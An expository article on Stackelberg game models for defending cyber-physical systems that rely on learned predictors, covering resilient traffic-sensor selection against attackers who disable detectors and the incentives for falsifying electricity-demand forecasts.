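# Stackelberg games between attackers and defenders of cyber-physical systems that rely on learned predictors

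## Why the defender of infrastructure is modelled as moving first

In a Stackelberg game, a leader makes a move that it cannot take back, and a follower responds after seeing all or part of that move. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the model in 1934 for markets in which one firm sets its output before its competitors do. Security researchers later adopted it for attackers who study a defender's protections before striking. One line of this work concerns power grids, road networks and chemical plants whose operators rely on models trained on sensor data. The defender first chooses the sensors, the trained model or the rule for raising an alarm, and the attacker then chooses which sensors to disable or falsify.

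### Predictors and the sensors that feed them

A cyber-physical system is a physical process, such as a grid or a chemical plant, that computers measure and control. Sensors report temperatures, voltages or vehicle counts, and a controller acts on the reports. In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018) give the example of a nuclear reactor whose controller cools it when the temperature reading is too high and heats it when the reading is too low. An attacker who takes over the thermometer can send low readings that make the controller heat the reactor beyond safe temperatures, without needing access to the controller itself.

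A predictor is a model fitted to past data that estimates an unseen or future quantity from sensor readings. It can do two different jobs in a cyber-physical system, one of which is to supply estimates that operators act on. A grid operator uses a forecast of this evening's demand to decide which power stations to run, so a wrong forecast leads to a wrong schedule. A traffic centre estimates the flow on roads without detectors from the roads that have them.

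The other job is to check the sensors against each other. Ghafouri and colleagues fit one model per sensor, $f_s(y_{-s})$, which predicts the reading of sensor $s$ from the readings of all the others. The gap between prediction and reading is the residual,

$$r_s = |f_s(y_{-s}) - y_s|,$$

and an alarm sounds when the residual exceeds a threshold $\tau_s$. Because the models learn from normal operation, a large residual means that the sensor has stopped agreeing with its neighbours in the usual way.

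An attacker can disable a sensor, by breaking it or blocking its messages, or can leave it running and add errors to its reports, which engineers call false data injection. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the threats to companies that run many small generators and batteries as one fleet. In either case, the usual limit on the attacker is an attack budget, the largest number of sensors he can reach.

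Disabling a sensor leaves a gap that the operator can see and gives the predictor less data. In *Moving Target Defense for Robust Monitoring of Electric Grid Transformers* (2020), for instance, losing a sensor prevents the defender from identifying some of the transformers it was monitoring, and its payoff drops accordingly. False data leaves no such gap, so the operator keeps using the reading. The alarm limits what the attacker can do, since a stealthy attack must keep every residual below its threshold.

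How far an attacker can falsify a reading without setting off an alarm depends on how many sensors he controls. Suppose three thermometers in one tank all read 100 degrees, the prediction for each is the average of the other two, and an alarm sounds when a reading differs from its prediction by more than 2 degrees. An attacker who controls one thermometer can lower its reading by 2 degrees. With two, he can lower the first by about 2.7 degrees if he also lowers the second by about 1.3. To lower the first further, he would have to lower the second further too, and the third thermometer would then read more than 2 degrees above its prediction and set off its alarm. With all three, he can lower the readings together by any amount, because each still matches its prediction.

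### What the attacker gets to see

A road detector sits in the asphalt for years, and its owner cannot move it on the morning of an attack. Its position is not much of a secret either. For *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) had teams of military officers gather data on real infrastructure systems from public sources alone, and found that these sources often held everything needed to plan a devastating attack. Sometimes the defence is visible simply because it takes up space. In *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages*, Petruzziello, Fioravanti and Oliva (2026) study drones that hem in a hijacked member of their fleet. The hijacker can observe where the other drones are before choosing a command.

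A trained model is harder to see than a drone, but its parameters also stay the same until the operator retrains it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) point out that an adversary who moves after training has time to watch how the system behaves and learn from it. Sensors and models both work as commitments, meaning choices made in advance that the attacker can take as given, so the defender moves first whether or not this is to his advantage.

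Many of the models also assume that the attacker knows everything. Ghafouri and colleagues, for a worst case, give their attacker complete knowledge of the plant and its anomaly detectors. *Attack Resilient Interconnected Second Order Systems* (2019) similarly justifies making the defender the leader on the grounds that the defender needs to consider the worst case. Brown and colleagues call the assumption of complete knowledge "strong but prudent" because, if the attacker's knowledge is imperfect, the defender can suffer no worse than the model predicts.

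The guarantee that a poorly informed attacker can do no more damage than a well-informed one depends on the attacker gaining exactly what the defender loses. In that case, the attacker's best move is also the one that does the most damage. An attacker with some other aim, such as stealing electricity, might mistakenly choose an action that harms the defender more than the well-informed choice would have.

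Assuming that the attacker has perfect knowledge also makes the model less realistic. Rios Insua and colleagues write that such knowledge almost never occurs in practice, except perhaps among insiders, and that attackers in security commonly have only partial knowledge. A defender who prepares for an all-knowing attacker may spend money on protection against attacks that nobody could plan, and forgoes any benefit that secrecy might have provided.

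The defender also needs information about the attacker. *Robust and Scalable Game-theoretic Security Investment Methods for Voltage Stability* (2022) models attacks on electrical loads as a game in which the attacker moves second and sees the defence, so he does not need to know the operator's costs. The operator has to predict the attack, and therefore needs to know the attacker's costs. Where he does not know them, the method substitutes a lower bound, which assumes that attacks cost the attacker no more than they really do. Algikar and colleagues have the defender keep a probability distribution over possible attackers and revise it as evidence comes in, which makes the game a Bayesian Stackelberg game.

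The assumption that an attacker can see the defence is generally more plausible than the assumption that a defender knows the attacker's motives. Hardware and trained models stay in place for long periods, while attackers have good reason to hide their goals and resources. Rios Insua and colleagues criticise most game-theoretic work on machine learning under attack for assuming that both players' parameters are common knowledge, even though people in this setting routinely conceal information.

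### One optimisation inside another

Write $x$ for the defender's choice from a set $X$ of defences he can afford, and $y$ for the attacker's choice from a set $Y$ of attacks within his budget. Let $L(x,y)$ be the defender's loss and $G(x,y)$ the attacker's gain. Against a given defence, the attacker's best responses are the attacks that gain him the most:

$$B(x) = \arg\max_{y \in Y} G(x,y).$$

The defender then solves

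$$\min_{x \in X} L(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y \in B(x).$$

A defence that solves this problem, together with the attacker's best response to it, is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Petruzziello and colleagues define it this way, with a loss for the leader and a payoff for the follower. Mathematicians call the problem a bilevel (two-level) optimisation because its constraint contains another optimisation problem. To evaluate even one candidate defence, the defender must first solve the attacker's problem, which can take a great deal of computing when there are many sensors.

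In a zero-sum game one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Then $G = L$ and the problem shortens to

$$\min_{x \in X} \max_{y \in Y} L(x,y).$$

An example from Brown and colleagues shows the value of solving the inner problem. In their hypothetical grid of 48 nodes and 69 power lines, an attacker can cut four lines and a defender can protect eight. Their model also has a third level, in which the grid's operator reroutes power after the attack to keep the cost down. With no defence, the worst attack costs 915,023 dollars an hour in unmet demand. The best defence reduces this to 421,028 dollars, and it protects only two of the four lines cut in that attack. If the defender instead protects all four and places the other four protections as well as possible, the attacker cuts four different lines and the cost is 538,192 dollars an hour, almost 28 percent more. This plan is worse because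 it uses half its protections against an attack that suits an undefended grid, which nobody has a reason to make once the defences are up.

### A payoff table

The effect of moving first is easiest to see in a two-by-two table. The leader picks row U or D and the follower picks column L or R. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second, so both players now want large numbers.

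| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Conitzer (2016) uses the same game in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, with each of the leader's payoffs lowered by one, and calls it a common example. The lower payoffs do not affect the reasoning.

Suppose first that neither player sees the other's choice. The leader plays U because it gives her more than D in either column, 2 against 1 and 4 against 3. The follower can work this out, so he plays L, which he prefers against U, and the leader gets 2. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

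If the leader commits to D where the follower can see it, the follower compares 0 from L with 1 from R and plays R, and the leader gets 3. This is more than she gets in the simultaneous game, where she would never pick D. Announcing D would not be enough, as Conitzer notes, because once the follower had settled on R, the leader could switch back to U and get 4. A follower who expects this ignores the announcement and plays L. Installed equipment is a more credible commitment than an announcement.

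She can do better still with a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over her rows from which she draws one. Let $p$ be the probability of D. The follower expects $1-p$ from L and $p$ from R, so he plays R whenever $p$ is above one half, and the leader then expects

$$4(1-p) + 3p = 4 - p.$$

The leader wants $p$ to be as small as possible while the follower still chooses column R over column L. At an even mix, the follower is indifferent between the two columns, and the leader gets 3.5 if he plays R and 1.5 if he plays L.

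For this to work, the follower must see the probabilities but not the drawn row. If he saw the row, he would play L against U and R against D, and the even mix would give the leader an average of 2.5, less than she gets from always playing D. The attacker in *Moving Target Defense for Robust Monitoring of Electric Grid Transformers* meets this condition, because his reconnaissance tells him only how likely the defender is to switch on each set of sensors.

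### When the follower is indifferent

The leader's payoff from the even mix depends on which response the follower picks when he is indifferent. Under strong tie-breaking, he picks the response that is best for the leader. The even mix is then the Stackelberg equilibrium and gives her 3.5. Under pessimistic tie-breaking, which many papers call weak, he picks the response that is worst for her, and the even mix gives her 1.5.

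The pessimistic leader can still get close to 3.5. Putting probability 0.6 on D gives her 3.4, 0.51 gives 3.49 and 0.501 gives 3.499, because in each case R is strictly better for the follower and there is no tie to break. But every $p$ above one half gives less than 3.5, every $p$ below it gives at most 2, and one half itself gives 1.5. There is always a slightly better commitment and never a best one. In symbols, with $u$ for the leader's payoff, $\sigma$ for her mixed strategy and $B(\sigma)$ for the follower's best responses to it, the two values are

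$$\max_{\sigma} \max_{y \in B(\sigma)} u(\sigma,y) \quad \text{and} \quad \sup_{\sigma} \min_{y \in B(\sigma)} u(\sigma,y),$$

where the supremum is a limit that the leader may approach without reaching. Here both are 3.5.

The two values usually agree. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that they coincide for generic games, roughly those whose payoffs contain no special coincidences. Researchers often cite this theorem to justify assuming strong tie-breaking, but the paper shows that it justifies the assumption only for the value, not for the strategy. For payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the leader has, with probability one, a single optimal commitment. This is either a pure action to which the follower has only one best response, or a mixture at which the follower has another best response that would hurt the leader.

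In the table, the leader's payoff changes linearly with her probabilities as long as the follower sticks to one column, so she gains by shifting them in one direction until she reaches either a pure action or the point where the follower is about to switch. If her best strategy is a mixture, it therefore lies where the follower is indifferent between two columns. The follower's switch would leave her worse off, since otherwise she would have chosen probabilities that caused it.

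Choosing $p$ just inside the edge is not much safer. At $p = 0.51$, a follower who plays L by mistake loses only 0.02, while the leader's payoff drops from 3.49 to 1.49. At $p = 0.6$, the follower would lose 0.2 by the same mistake. Moving from 0.51 to 0.6 therefore lowers the leader's payoff by 0.09 but makes the follower's loss ten times larger, which seems worthwhile when the follower is a person with imperfect information about the defence.

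In a zero-sum game, it doesn't matter to the leader how the follower chooses between two equally good attacks, because both cause the leader the same loss. If the leader can commit to a mixed strategy, the order of moves also makes no difference, by von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, and Conitzer points out that the leader's Stackelberg and Nash strategies are the same. For games that are not zero-sum, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) proved in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that, generically, a leader who commits to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium.

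The proviso about mixtures matters for infrastructure. Suppose a defender can guard one of two identical sensors and an attacker can destroy one. If the attacker can see which sensor is guarded, he destroys the other. If the defender chooses by coin toss and the attacker knows only the odds, the attacked sensor survives half the time. A defender whose choice is fixed and fully visible may therefore do worse than one who moves at the same time as the attacker, but he still moves first because his equipment is already in place.

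Published models differ in what the defender commits to. This may be a fixed set of sensors, the probability of using each sensor, a set of alarm thresholds, the parameters of a predictor, or a policy that keeps learning. They also differ in what the attacker sees before acting. The attacker may see the entire defence, only the probabilities, or only what can be learned by probing the system.

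## Choosing traffic sensors when an attacker can disable some of them

A highway agency can afford detectors on only some stretches of freeway and has to estimate the traffic on the rest. In *Resilient Observation Selection in Adversarial Settings*, Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2015) study where to put the detectors if an attacker may later disable a few. The defender picks $N$ sites from a list of candidates. The attacker sees the chosen sites and disables $K$ of the detectors. A predictor then uses the remaining detectors to estimate a target, such as the average flow across the region.

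The attacker in this model can only stop readings, so those that still arrive are honest, unlike those in the chemical plant discussed later.

### Gaussian process regression

The predictor is Gaussian process regression, a method that treats the target and all the candidate readings as random variables with a joint normal distribution. To fit it, the operator estimates from past data a mean for each variable and a covariance for each pair, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Let $Y$ be the target, $S$ the set of working sensors and $x_S$ their readings. Given those readings, $Y$ is normally distributed with mean and variance

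$$\mu_{Y|S} = \mu_Y + \Sigma_{YS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \sigma^2_{Y|S} = \sigma^2_Y - \Sigma_{YS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{SY}.$$

$\Sigma_{SS}$ contains the covariances among the sensors, and $\Sigma_{YS}$ contains those between the target and the sensors. The mean is the prediction. The variance, called the posterior variance, is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once the sensor readings are known, and it equals the expected squared error of the prediction.

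The readings $x_S$ appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. Suppose a single sensor and the target both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A reading of 2 gives a prediction of 1.8 and a reading of 0 gives a prediction of 0, but the posterior variance is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ both times. That variance depends on how closely the sensor tracks the target, which the operator knows from past data before the day's traffic begins.

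Both players can therefore calculate the value of any group of surviving sensors before seeing any readings, which makes this a game over sets of sensors. This relies on the normal distribution. With many other predictors, the remaining uncertainty would depend on the readings, so the defender would also have to average over the possible readings.

### Planning for the sensors that survive

Without an attacker, the defender would choose the $N$ sensors that leave the smallest posterior variance. With one, Laszka and colleagues have the defender solve

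$$\min_{S \subseteq V,\ |S| = N}\ \ \max_{A \subseteq S,\ |A| = K}\ \sigma^2_{Y|(S \setminus A)},$$

where $V$ is the set of candidates, $A$ is the set the attacker disables and $S \setminus A$ is what remains. The attacker wants the variance as large as possible and the defender wants it as small as possible, so the game is zero-sum. The solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the defender commits to one fixed set, with no random draw of the kind used in the electricity case that follows.

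A small example shows how the attacker changes the defender's choice of sensors. Let the target and three sensors A, B and C all have variance 1. The sensors' correlations with the target are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, respectively. A and C have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and B is uncorrelated with both. The defender can choose two sensors, and the attacker can disable one.

| Sensors chosen | Variance without an attack | Variance after the worst attack | Sensor left |
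|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.03 | 0.84 | B |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.36 | C |
| B and C | 0.20 | 0.84 | B |

A and B are uncorrelated, so their contributions simply add up, and the variance falls to $1 - 0.81 - 0.16 = 0.03$. For A and C the formula gives

$$1 - \frac{0.81 + 0.64 - 2(0.9)(0.9)(0.8)}{1 - 0.81} \approx 0.19,$$

which is almost exactly what A achieves alone. As long as A works, C is close to useless, and a defender with no enemies would buy B. But once the attacker disables A, the defender with B is left with a variance of 0.84, while the defender with C is left with 0.36.

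So redundancy, which ordinary sensor selection tries to avoid, becomes valuable if it is the right kind. C is a good spare because it tracks the target well on its own, whereas a sensor that duplicated B would protect very little.

The min-max problem assumes that an attack will happen. If an attack instead comes with probability $p$, the expected variance is $0.03 + 0.81p$ with A and B, and about $0.19 + 0.17p$ with A and C. These are equal near $p = 0.25$. Below that, a defender who cares only about the average should buy B and accept the risk. For an accident that knocks out one of the two sensors at random, the threshold is higher, near 0.40, because half the time the accident hits the less important sensor.

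Engineers who plan for accidents usually average over the possible failures. In *Robust Optimal Experimental Design Accounting for Sensor Failure*, White, Smith and colleagues (2026) choose among 267 candidate positions for accelerometers on a vibrating structure, where the shaking may tear some of the sensors off. They minimise the average uncertainty over a list of failure scenarios. The resulting layouts share many positions with ordinary ones but do better on average when sensors fail. They note that one could minimise the maximum uncertainty instead, which is what a defender facing an attacker needs.

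Another weakness is that the attack budget counts sensors, so disabling A and C together uses as much of the budget as disabling any other pair. On a real freeway, two detectors whose readings match this closely may well be neighbours on the same cable, and then a single cut or jammer would disable both the sensor and its spare.

### How hard the attacker's problem is

Laszka and colleagues prove that finding the worst attack on a given selection of sensors is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P equals NP. Choosing the sensors is also NP-hard, even without an attacker, and remains so for every fixed $K$.

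The number of cases to check grows quickly even for modest problems. There are 10,295,472 ways to choose seven stations out of 37. If the attacker can disable three of the seven, there are 35 possible attacks on each choice, so an exhaustive search has to compute about 360 million variances.

Laszka and colleagues therefore propose a greedy attack, which disables one sensor at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss raises the variance most. It needs very little computing, but they prove that its result can be arbitrarily worse for the attacker than the best attack. This can happen when sensors are duplicates. Suppose two sensors always give identical readings and either of them alone leaves a variance of 0.01, while a third, uncorrelated with them, has a correlation of 0.05 with the target. The attacker can disable two. Removing one duplicate changes nothing, because the other still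 reports, so the greedy attacker first removes the weak third sensor. He then removes one duplicate and ends with a variance of 0.01. Removing both duplicates would have left a variance of 0.9975. The gap grows without limit as the duplicates become more accurate.

Resilient layouts include near-duplicate sensors by design, so a defender who tests one with the greedy attack may overestimate its safety. The practical effect depends on the data.

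### Building the selection one sensor at a time

The usual shortcut for choosing sensors is also greedy. It starts with none and repeatedly adds the one that lowers the variance most. This fails at the first step against an attacker, who can disable every sensor until the defender has more than $K$. No candidate lowers the variance before then, so the method has no basis for choosing between them.

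Laszka and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the first $K+1$ sensors together. The attacker will disable all but the least informative of these, so the best group is the $K+1$ sensors that individually predict the target best, which the defender can find by ranking the candidates. The algorithm then adds sensors one at a time, choosing the candidate that gives the lowest variance after the worst attack on the enlarged set. In the example, it picks A and C at the start, which is optimal. To choose seven of 37 stations when three can be attacked, it computes about 2,100 variances instead of 360 million, even if it checks every attack at each step.

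How close this comes to the best selection depends on submodularity, or diminishing returns. A set function $f$ is submodular if adding a sensor to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. If $f$ also never decreases when a sensor is added, the ordinary greedy method reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value. Nemhauser and colleagues showed this in 1978, and *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) proves it in a few lines. Each greedy step closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best set of $k$ sensors, so after $k$ steps at most $(1-1/k)^k \le 1/e$ of the original gap is left.

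Reduction in variance often has diminishing returns, but not always. Suppose a road detector's readings drift in the rain, but rain does not affect traffic flow. A nearby rain gauge is useless for estimating traffic on its own, but it helps when combined with the detector because the operator can subtract the drift. Das and Kempe introduced the submodularity ratio $\gamma$ in 2011 to measure how far a function departs from submodularity. It is the smallest ratio of the summed gains from adding several sensors separately to the gain from adding them all at once. A submodular function has a ratio of 1, and for a ratio below 1 the greedy guarantee weakens to $1 - e^{-\gamma}$.

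An attacker creates this kind of problem even when the underlying variance is well behaved. Suppose the defender in the example already has B and measures success by the reduction in variance that remains after the worst attack. Adding A guarantees a reduction of only 0.16, because the attacker will disable A and leave B. Adding C also guarantees 0.16. Adding both guarantees 0.80, because the attacker can disable only one sensor. The separate gains sum to 0.32, or 40 percent of the joint gain.

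Starting from the empty set, the ratio would be zero, because any single sensor gains nothing. Laszka and colleagues therefore define a resilient submodularity ratio, which considers only starting sets of at least $K$ sensors taken from a given set $U$:

$$\gamma_{U,N,K}(f) = \min_{\substack{L \subseteq U,\ |L| \ge K \\ |S| \le N,\ S \cap L = \emptyset}} \frac{\sum_{X \in S}\left[f(L \cup \{X\}) - f(L)\right]}{f(L \cup S) - f(L)}.$$

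With $f$ as the reduction that survives the worst attack, $S_G$ as the greedy selection, OPT as the best achievable value, and $\gamma$ as the ratio for $U = S_G$, they prove

$$f(S_G) \ \ge\ \mathrm{OPT}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{\gamma}{N}\right)^{N-K}\right].$$

The ratio covers only starting sets inside the greedy selection, so the poor start from B does not count in the example. The ratio is 1 for a start from A or C.

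With $\gamma = 1$ and seven sensors, the bound guarantees about 60 percent of the optimum against an attacker who disables one sensor, and about 14 percent against one who disables six. The second figure is far too low, because in that case the algorithm consists only of its first step, which is exactly optimal.

The bound is also weaker than its percentage suggests, because it applies to the reduction in variance, not the variance itself. If the best selection would reduce the variance from 1 to 0.05, a selection that achieves 60 percent of that reduction leaves a variance of 0.43, more than eight times as much. Laszka and colleagues write that the objective is usually close to submodular in practice, but they report no value of the ratio for their traffic data, so their evidence that the method works is the experiment.

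The defender can find an optimal selection in polynomial time in one special case, when the covariance graph is a tree, meaning that it has no loops. This graph has a node for the target and for each sensor, and an edge between any two nodes whose covariance is not zero. In a tree, the sensors fall into branches that are uncorrelated with one another, and each branch connects to the target through a single sensor. The branches' contributions add up, and disabling the connecting sensor removes the whole branch's contribution, so the attacker does best by disabling the connecting sensors of the $K$ most valuable branches. Freeway sensors are unlikely to form such a tree, because traffic on most roads rises and falls with the same rush hours and nearly every pair of stations is correlated.

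### One objective for every attack

In an earlier paper, *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives* (2007), Krause, McMahan and colleagues considered a defender who picks a set of observations and an adversary who then picks one of several objective functions $F_1, \dots, F_m$ to score that set. Each objective might measure the accuracy of a temperature map at a different place, or the speed of detecting contamination that enters a water network at a different point.

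They show that a greedy method that tries to raise the lowest score at each step can fail badly. Suppose there are two objectives and we can choose two observations. Observation $s_1$ fully satisfies only the first objective and $s_2$ only the second, while $t_1$ and $t_2$ each add a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ to both. Adding $s_1$ or $s_2$ first would leave the lowest score at zero, so the greedy method picks $t_1$ and then $t_2$, for a lowest score of $2\varepsilon$. Choosing $s_1$ and $s_2$ would have given a lowest score of 1.

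Krause and colleagues' algorithm, SATURATE, tries a target level $c$, caps every objective at that level, and greedily adds observations to raise the average of the capped objectives. The cap prevents a high score on one objective from making up for a low score on another, so the average reaches $c$ only when every objective does. If this takes too many observations, the algorithm lowers $c$; otherwise it raises it. The result is at least as good as the best set of the allowed size, but it may exceed that size by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the summed objectives. Some relaxation of this kind is unavoidable, because Krause and colleagues prove that for arbitrary collections of submodular objectives, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum at the original size unless P equals NP.

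This scheme can handle disabled sensors if the defender writes down one objective for each possible attack. With 37 candidate stations, that means 37 objectives when the attacker can disable one, 7,770 when he can disable three and about 2.3 million when he can disable six. Laszka and colleagues reject the approach for this reason. *Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (2008), the journal version by Krause, McMahan and colleagues, also lets the defender trade worst-case performance against average-case performance, which the pure min-max problem does not. That would suit a defender who thinks an attack is possible but unlikely.

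The objectives in the sensor problem all come from one function with different sensors missing. Orlin, Schulz and Udwani (2015), in *Robust Monotone Submodular Function Maximization*, use this structure to give the first algorithms that guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum without selecting more sensors than the budget allows. In their simplest case, the attacker can disable one sensor and every sensor has an exact duplicate available. Duplicating every choice uses half the budget and guarantees about 39 percent of the optimum. Duplicating only the first two greedy choices guarantees close to 63 percent when the selection is large, which is the best any efficient algorithm can guarantee even without an attacker. Two duplicates are enough because losing one sensor matters little when the value is spread evenly across the greedy choices, and when a couple of sensors hold most of the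 value, they are the first two chosen and so have duplicates.

Orlin and colleagues assume submodularity, which the rain gauge violates. Bogunovic, Zhao and Cevher (2018), in *Robust Maximization of Non-Submodular Objectives*, drop the assumption and explicitly cover variance reduction in Gaussian processes. Like the algorithm of Laszka and colleagues, theirs takes the individually best items first. It then fills the remaining places by ordinary greedy selection from the other candidates, ignoring the attacker, so it never has to solve the attack problem.

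The algorithm's guarantee depends on how noisy the sensors are. For large selections from which the attacker removes only a small share, it is 38.7 percent of the optimum if the function is submodular. For variance reduction where the noise has the same variance as the signal, the formulas give only about 7 percent. Like the earlier bound, the guarantee limits how bad the result can be but is a poor guide to ordinary performance, and the test results look much better. With 50 observations removed, the algorithm beat both plain greedy selection and a simple ranking of the candidates in every reported setting.

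### The test on Bay Area freeways

Laszka and colleagues tried their method on data from California's freeway monitoring system. Their candidate sensors were 37 stations in the San Francisco Bay Area with complete hourly records for January, and they predicted the average of all flow measurements in the area.

On these roads, the greedy attack often did exactly as much damage as the best attack found by exhaustive search, for attacks on one to seven sensors. At worst, with four sensors disabled, the variance was less than 4 percent below the true maximum. So the twin detectors that can make the greedy attack perform poorly in theory caused little trouble here. The greedy defence was similarly close to the best possible selection of seven stations, and often identical to it. Both greedy methods ran in under a minute.

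They then compared the best resilient selection of seven stations with the best ordinary one. The ordinary selection's posterior variance was 17 to 49 percent higher when the attacker disabled one or two stations, 711 percent higher when he disabled five, and 502 percent higher when he disabled six. Variance is a squared error, so the typical error differs by less. It is 8 to 22 percent larger with one or two stations disabled, and not quite three times as large with five.

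The gains are very large only when the attacker can disable five or six of the seven stations. Little information is left then, so performance depends on how well the last one or two detectors predict by themselves. Ordinary selection does not ensure that they predict well alone, because it chooses stations for what they add to the others. When the attacker can disable fewer stations, the gains are moderate.

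When no attack occurred, the ordinary selection had a lower variance than the resilient one, by less than 9 percent for $K = 1$ and 2 and by less than 32 percent for larger $K$. Preparing for a small attack therefore raises the variance in normal operation by up to about 10 percent, and preparing for a large one may raise it by up to 47 percent. The increase seems acceptable for one or two disabled stations if attacks are at all likely. Preparing for the loss of nearly every station is harder to justify unless the operator seriously expects it.

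All these figures are posterior variances computed from the estimated covariances, not errors measured on later traffic. If an accident or a holiday breaks the usual pattern between stations, a spare sensor that agreed with its partner throughout January might stop agreeing with it, and the computed variance would not reflect the change. Laszka and colleagues mention consistent results on other datasets, including air-quality measurements from Beijing and Shanghai, but present only the traffic results.

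### Placing sensors together with a learned detector

More recent work replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network and trains it while choosing the sensors. *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection* (Elnour, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) does this for power grids. Its predictor has a different purpose, which is to detect falsified measurements. The predictor is a graph transformer, a neural network that passes information along the grid's lines, and its training penalises outputs that violate the physical relations between voltage, current and power.

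A genetic algorithm proposes sensor layouts, trains a detector for each, and keeps the better layouts, which it combines and alters to produce the next generation. It searches for layouts that minimise both the number of sensors and the detector's loss. It penalises a layout if the sensors do not form a connected network, if part of the grid has no sensor nearby, or if fewer than two sensors watch a given point.

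This optimisation uses false data generated by fixed recipes, rather than by an attacker who responds to the layout. Some recipes scale the readings slightly, and others shift them by a random share of their normal range. For testing, Elnour and colleagues add attacks of a type absent from training, which move load between parts of the grid while keeping the total unchanged. These attacks fairly test whether the detector generalises, but no recipe is designed to exploit the weak points of a particular layout. In terms of the min-max problem, the method minimises over layouts but does not maximise over attacks.

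Averaged over seven test grids, the detector caught about 86 percent of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of about 0.2 percent. The sensor layouts contributed less, raising accuracy over the existing sensors by 2.3 to 2.8 percent on three grids, making little difference on two and slightly lowering it on the other two. Their advantage was clearer when Elnour and colleagues switched off sensors at random, up to a number equal to 30 percent of the grid's nodes. Averaged over the different levels of failure, accuracy was then 4.8 percent better than with the existing sensors, while two rival placement methods each improved it by 3 percent.

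Random failures test a sensor layout less severely than an attacker who can study it. In the three-sensor example, the pair A and B leaves an average variance of 0.515 when one of the two fails at random, and 0.84 when an attacker chooses which one fails. Average accuracy under random failures is always at least as high as accuracy under the worst failure of the same size, but the reported averages do not show how large the difference is. A layout might score well on average because most of its sensors matter little, yet still depend on two or three that an attacker would disable first.

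Requiring two sensors per point gives some protection whatever causes a failure, because a layout that fully meets the requirement still has a sensor near every point after losing any one. But the requirement is enforced through a penalty, so the algorithm can return a layout that violates it if it finds none that satisfies every requirement. Even with a sensor still near every point, the detector may not work well after losing one, because it was trained on the full set of readings.

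To turn this into a Stackelberg game, the designers would have to search for the most damaging attack on each layout and its trained detector, then score the layout under that attack. This would take a lot of computation, since the genetic algorithm keeps a population of 20 to 50 layouts and already trains detectors during its search. The Bay Area results suggest that a greedy search for attacks might be enough when the attacker only disables sensors, but this would need to be checked for a neural network. Attacks that falsify readings are harder to search for, because the attacker chooses both which sensors to corrupt and how much to change each reading. Elnour and colleagues leave training against adversarial attacks to future work.

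## Forecasting electricity demand from randomly chosen meters

In *Design of Load Forecast Systems Resilient Against Cyber-Attacks*, Barreto and Koutsoukos (2019) study a utility that forecasts its customers' electricity demand from their meters while an attacker falsifies some of the readings. The attacker in the traffic case could only silence sensors. The utility moves first and commits to a choice of meters and the predictors that use them. Barreto and Koutsoukos propose picking the meters at random, so that some of the false readings never reach the forecast.

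The attacker is a company that generates electricity, and his motive comes from the way wholesale markets settle a wrong forecast.

### How a generator profits from a low forecast

Some power systems run two markets one after the other. In the day-ahead market, buyers and sellers commit to quantities for each hour of the next day. The real-time market then settles whatever difference remains between those commitments and actual demand. A utility buys its forecast $\hat y(t)$ a day ahead and trades the error $y(t) - \hat y(t)$ in real time, so it pays

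$$\sum_t \left[\hat y(t)\, p_{\mathrm{DA}}(t) + \big(y(t) - \hat y(t)\big)\, p_{\mathrm{RT}}(t)\right],$$

where $p_{\mathrm{DA}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{RT}}$ are the two prices.

Suppose customers will use 100 megawatt-hours in some hour, and a megawatt-hour costs 40 dollars in the day-ahead market and 50 dollars in the real-time market. With a correct forecast, the utility pays 4,000 dollars. With a forecast of 90, it pays 3,600 dollars day-ahead and 500 dollars for the other 10 megawatt-hours in real time, a total of 4,100 dollars. The generators produce the same 100 megawatt-hours either way and collect an extra 100 dollars. If the real-time price were 30 dollars instead, the low forecast would save the utility 100 dollars at the generators' expense.

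An attack that lowers the forecast by $\delta(t)$ earns the generators $\sum_t \delta(t)\,[p_{\mathrm{RT}}(t) - p_{\mathrm{DA}}(t)]$, where $p_{\mathrm{RT}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{DA}}$ are the real-time and day-ahead prices. Barreto and Koutsoukos show that if the forecast shift is independent of the gap between these prices, lowering forecasts is profitable when real-time prices are higher than day-ahead prices on average, and raising them is profitable when real-time prices are lower on average. They then assume the first case, so their attacker wants the utility to underestimate demand.

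This account of the profit depends on the assumption that the attack leaves prices unchanged. Removing ten megawatt-hours of demand from the day-ahead market would normally lower the price there. If it fell from 40 to 38 dollars in the example, the utility would pay 3,420 plus 500 dollars, or 3,920, which is less than before the attack. The generators as a group would earn less, although one that had held back capacity for the real-time market might still gain.

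The system operator may also have its own forecast. *A Risk-Based Equilibrium Analysis of Energy Imbalance Reserve in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets* (2025) points out that many operators schedule power stations ahead of time from a load forecast instead of from buyers' bids. In that case, deceiving one utility does not necessarily leave the grid short of running plants, and the real-time price is less likely to jump.

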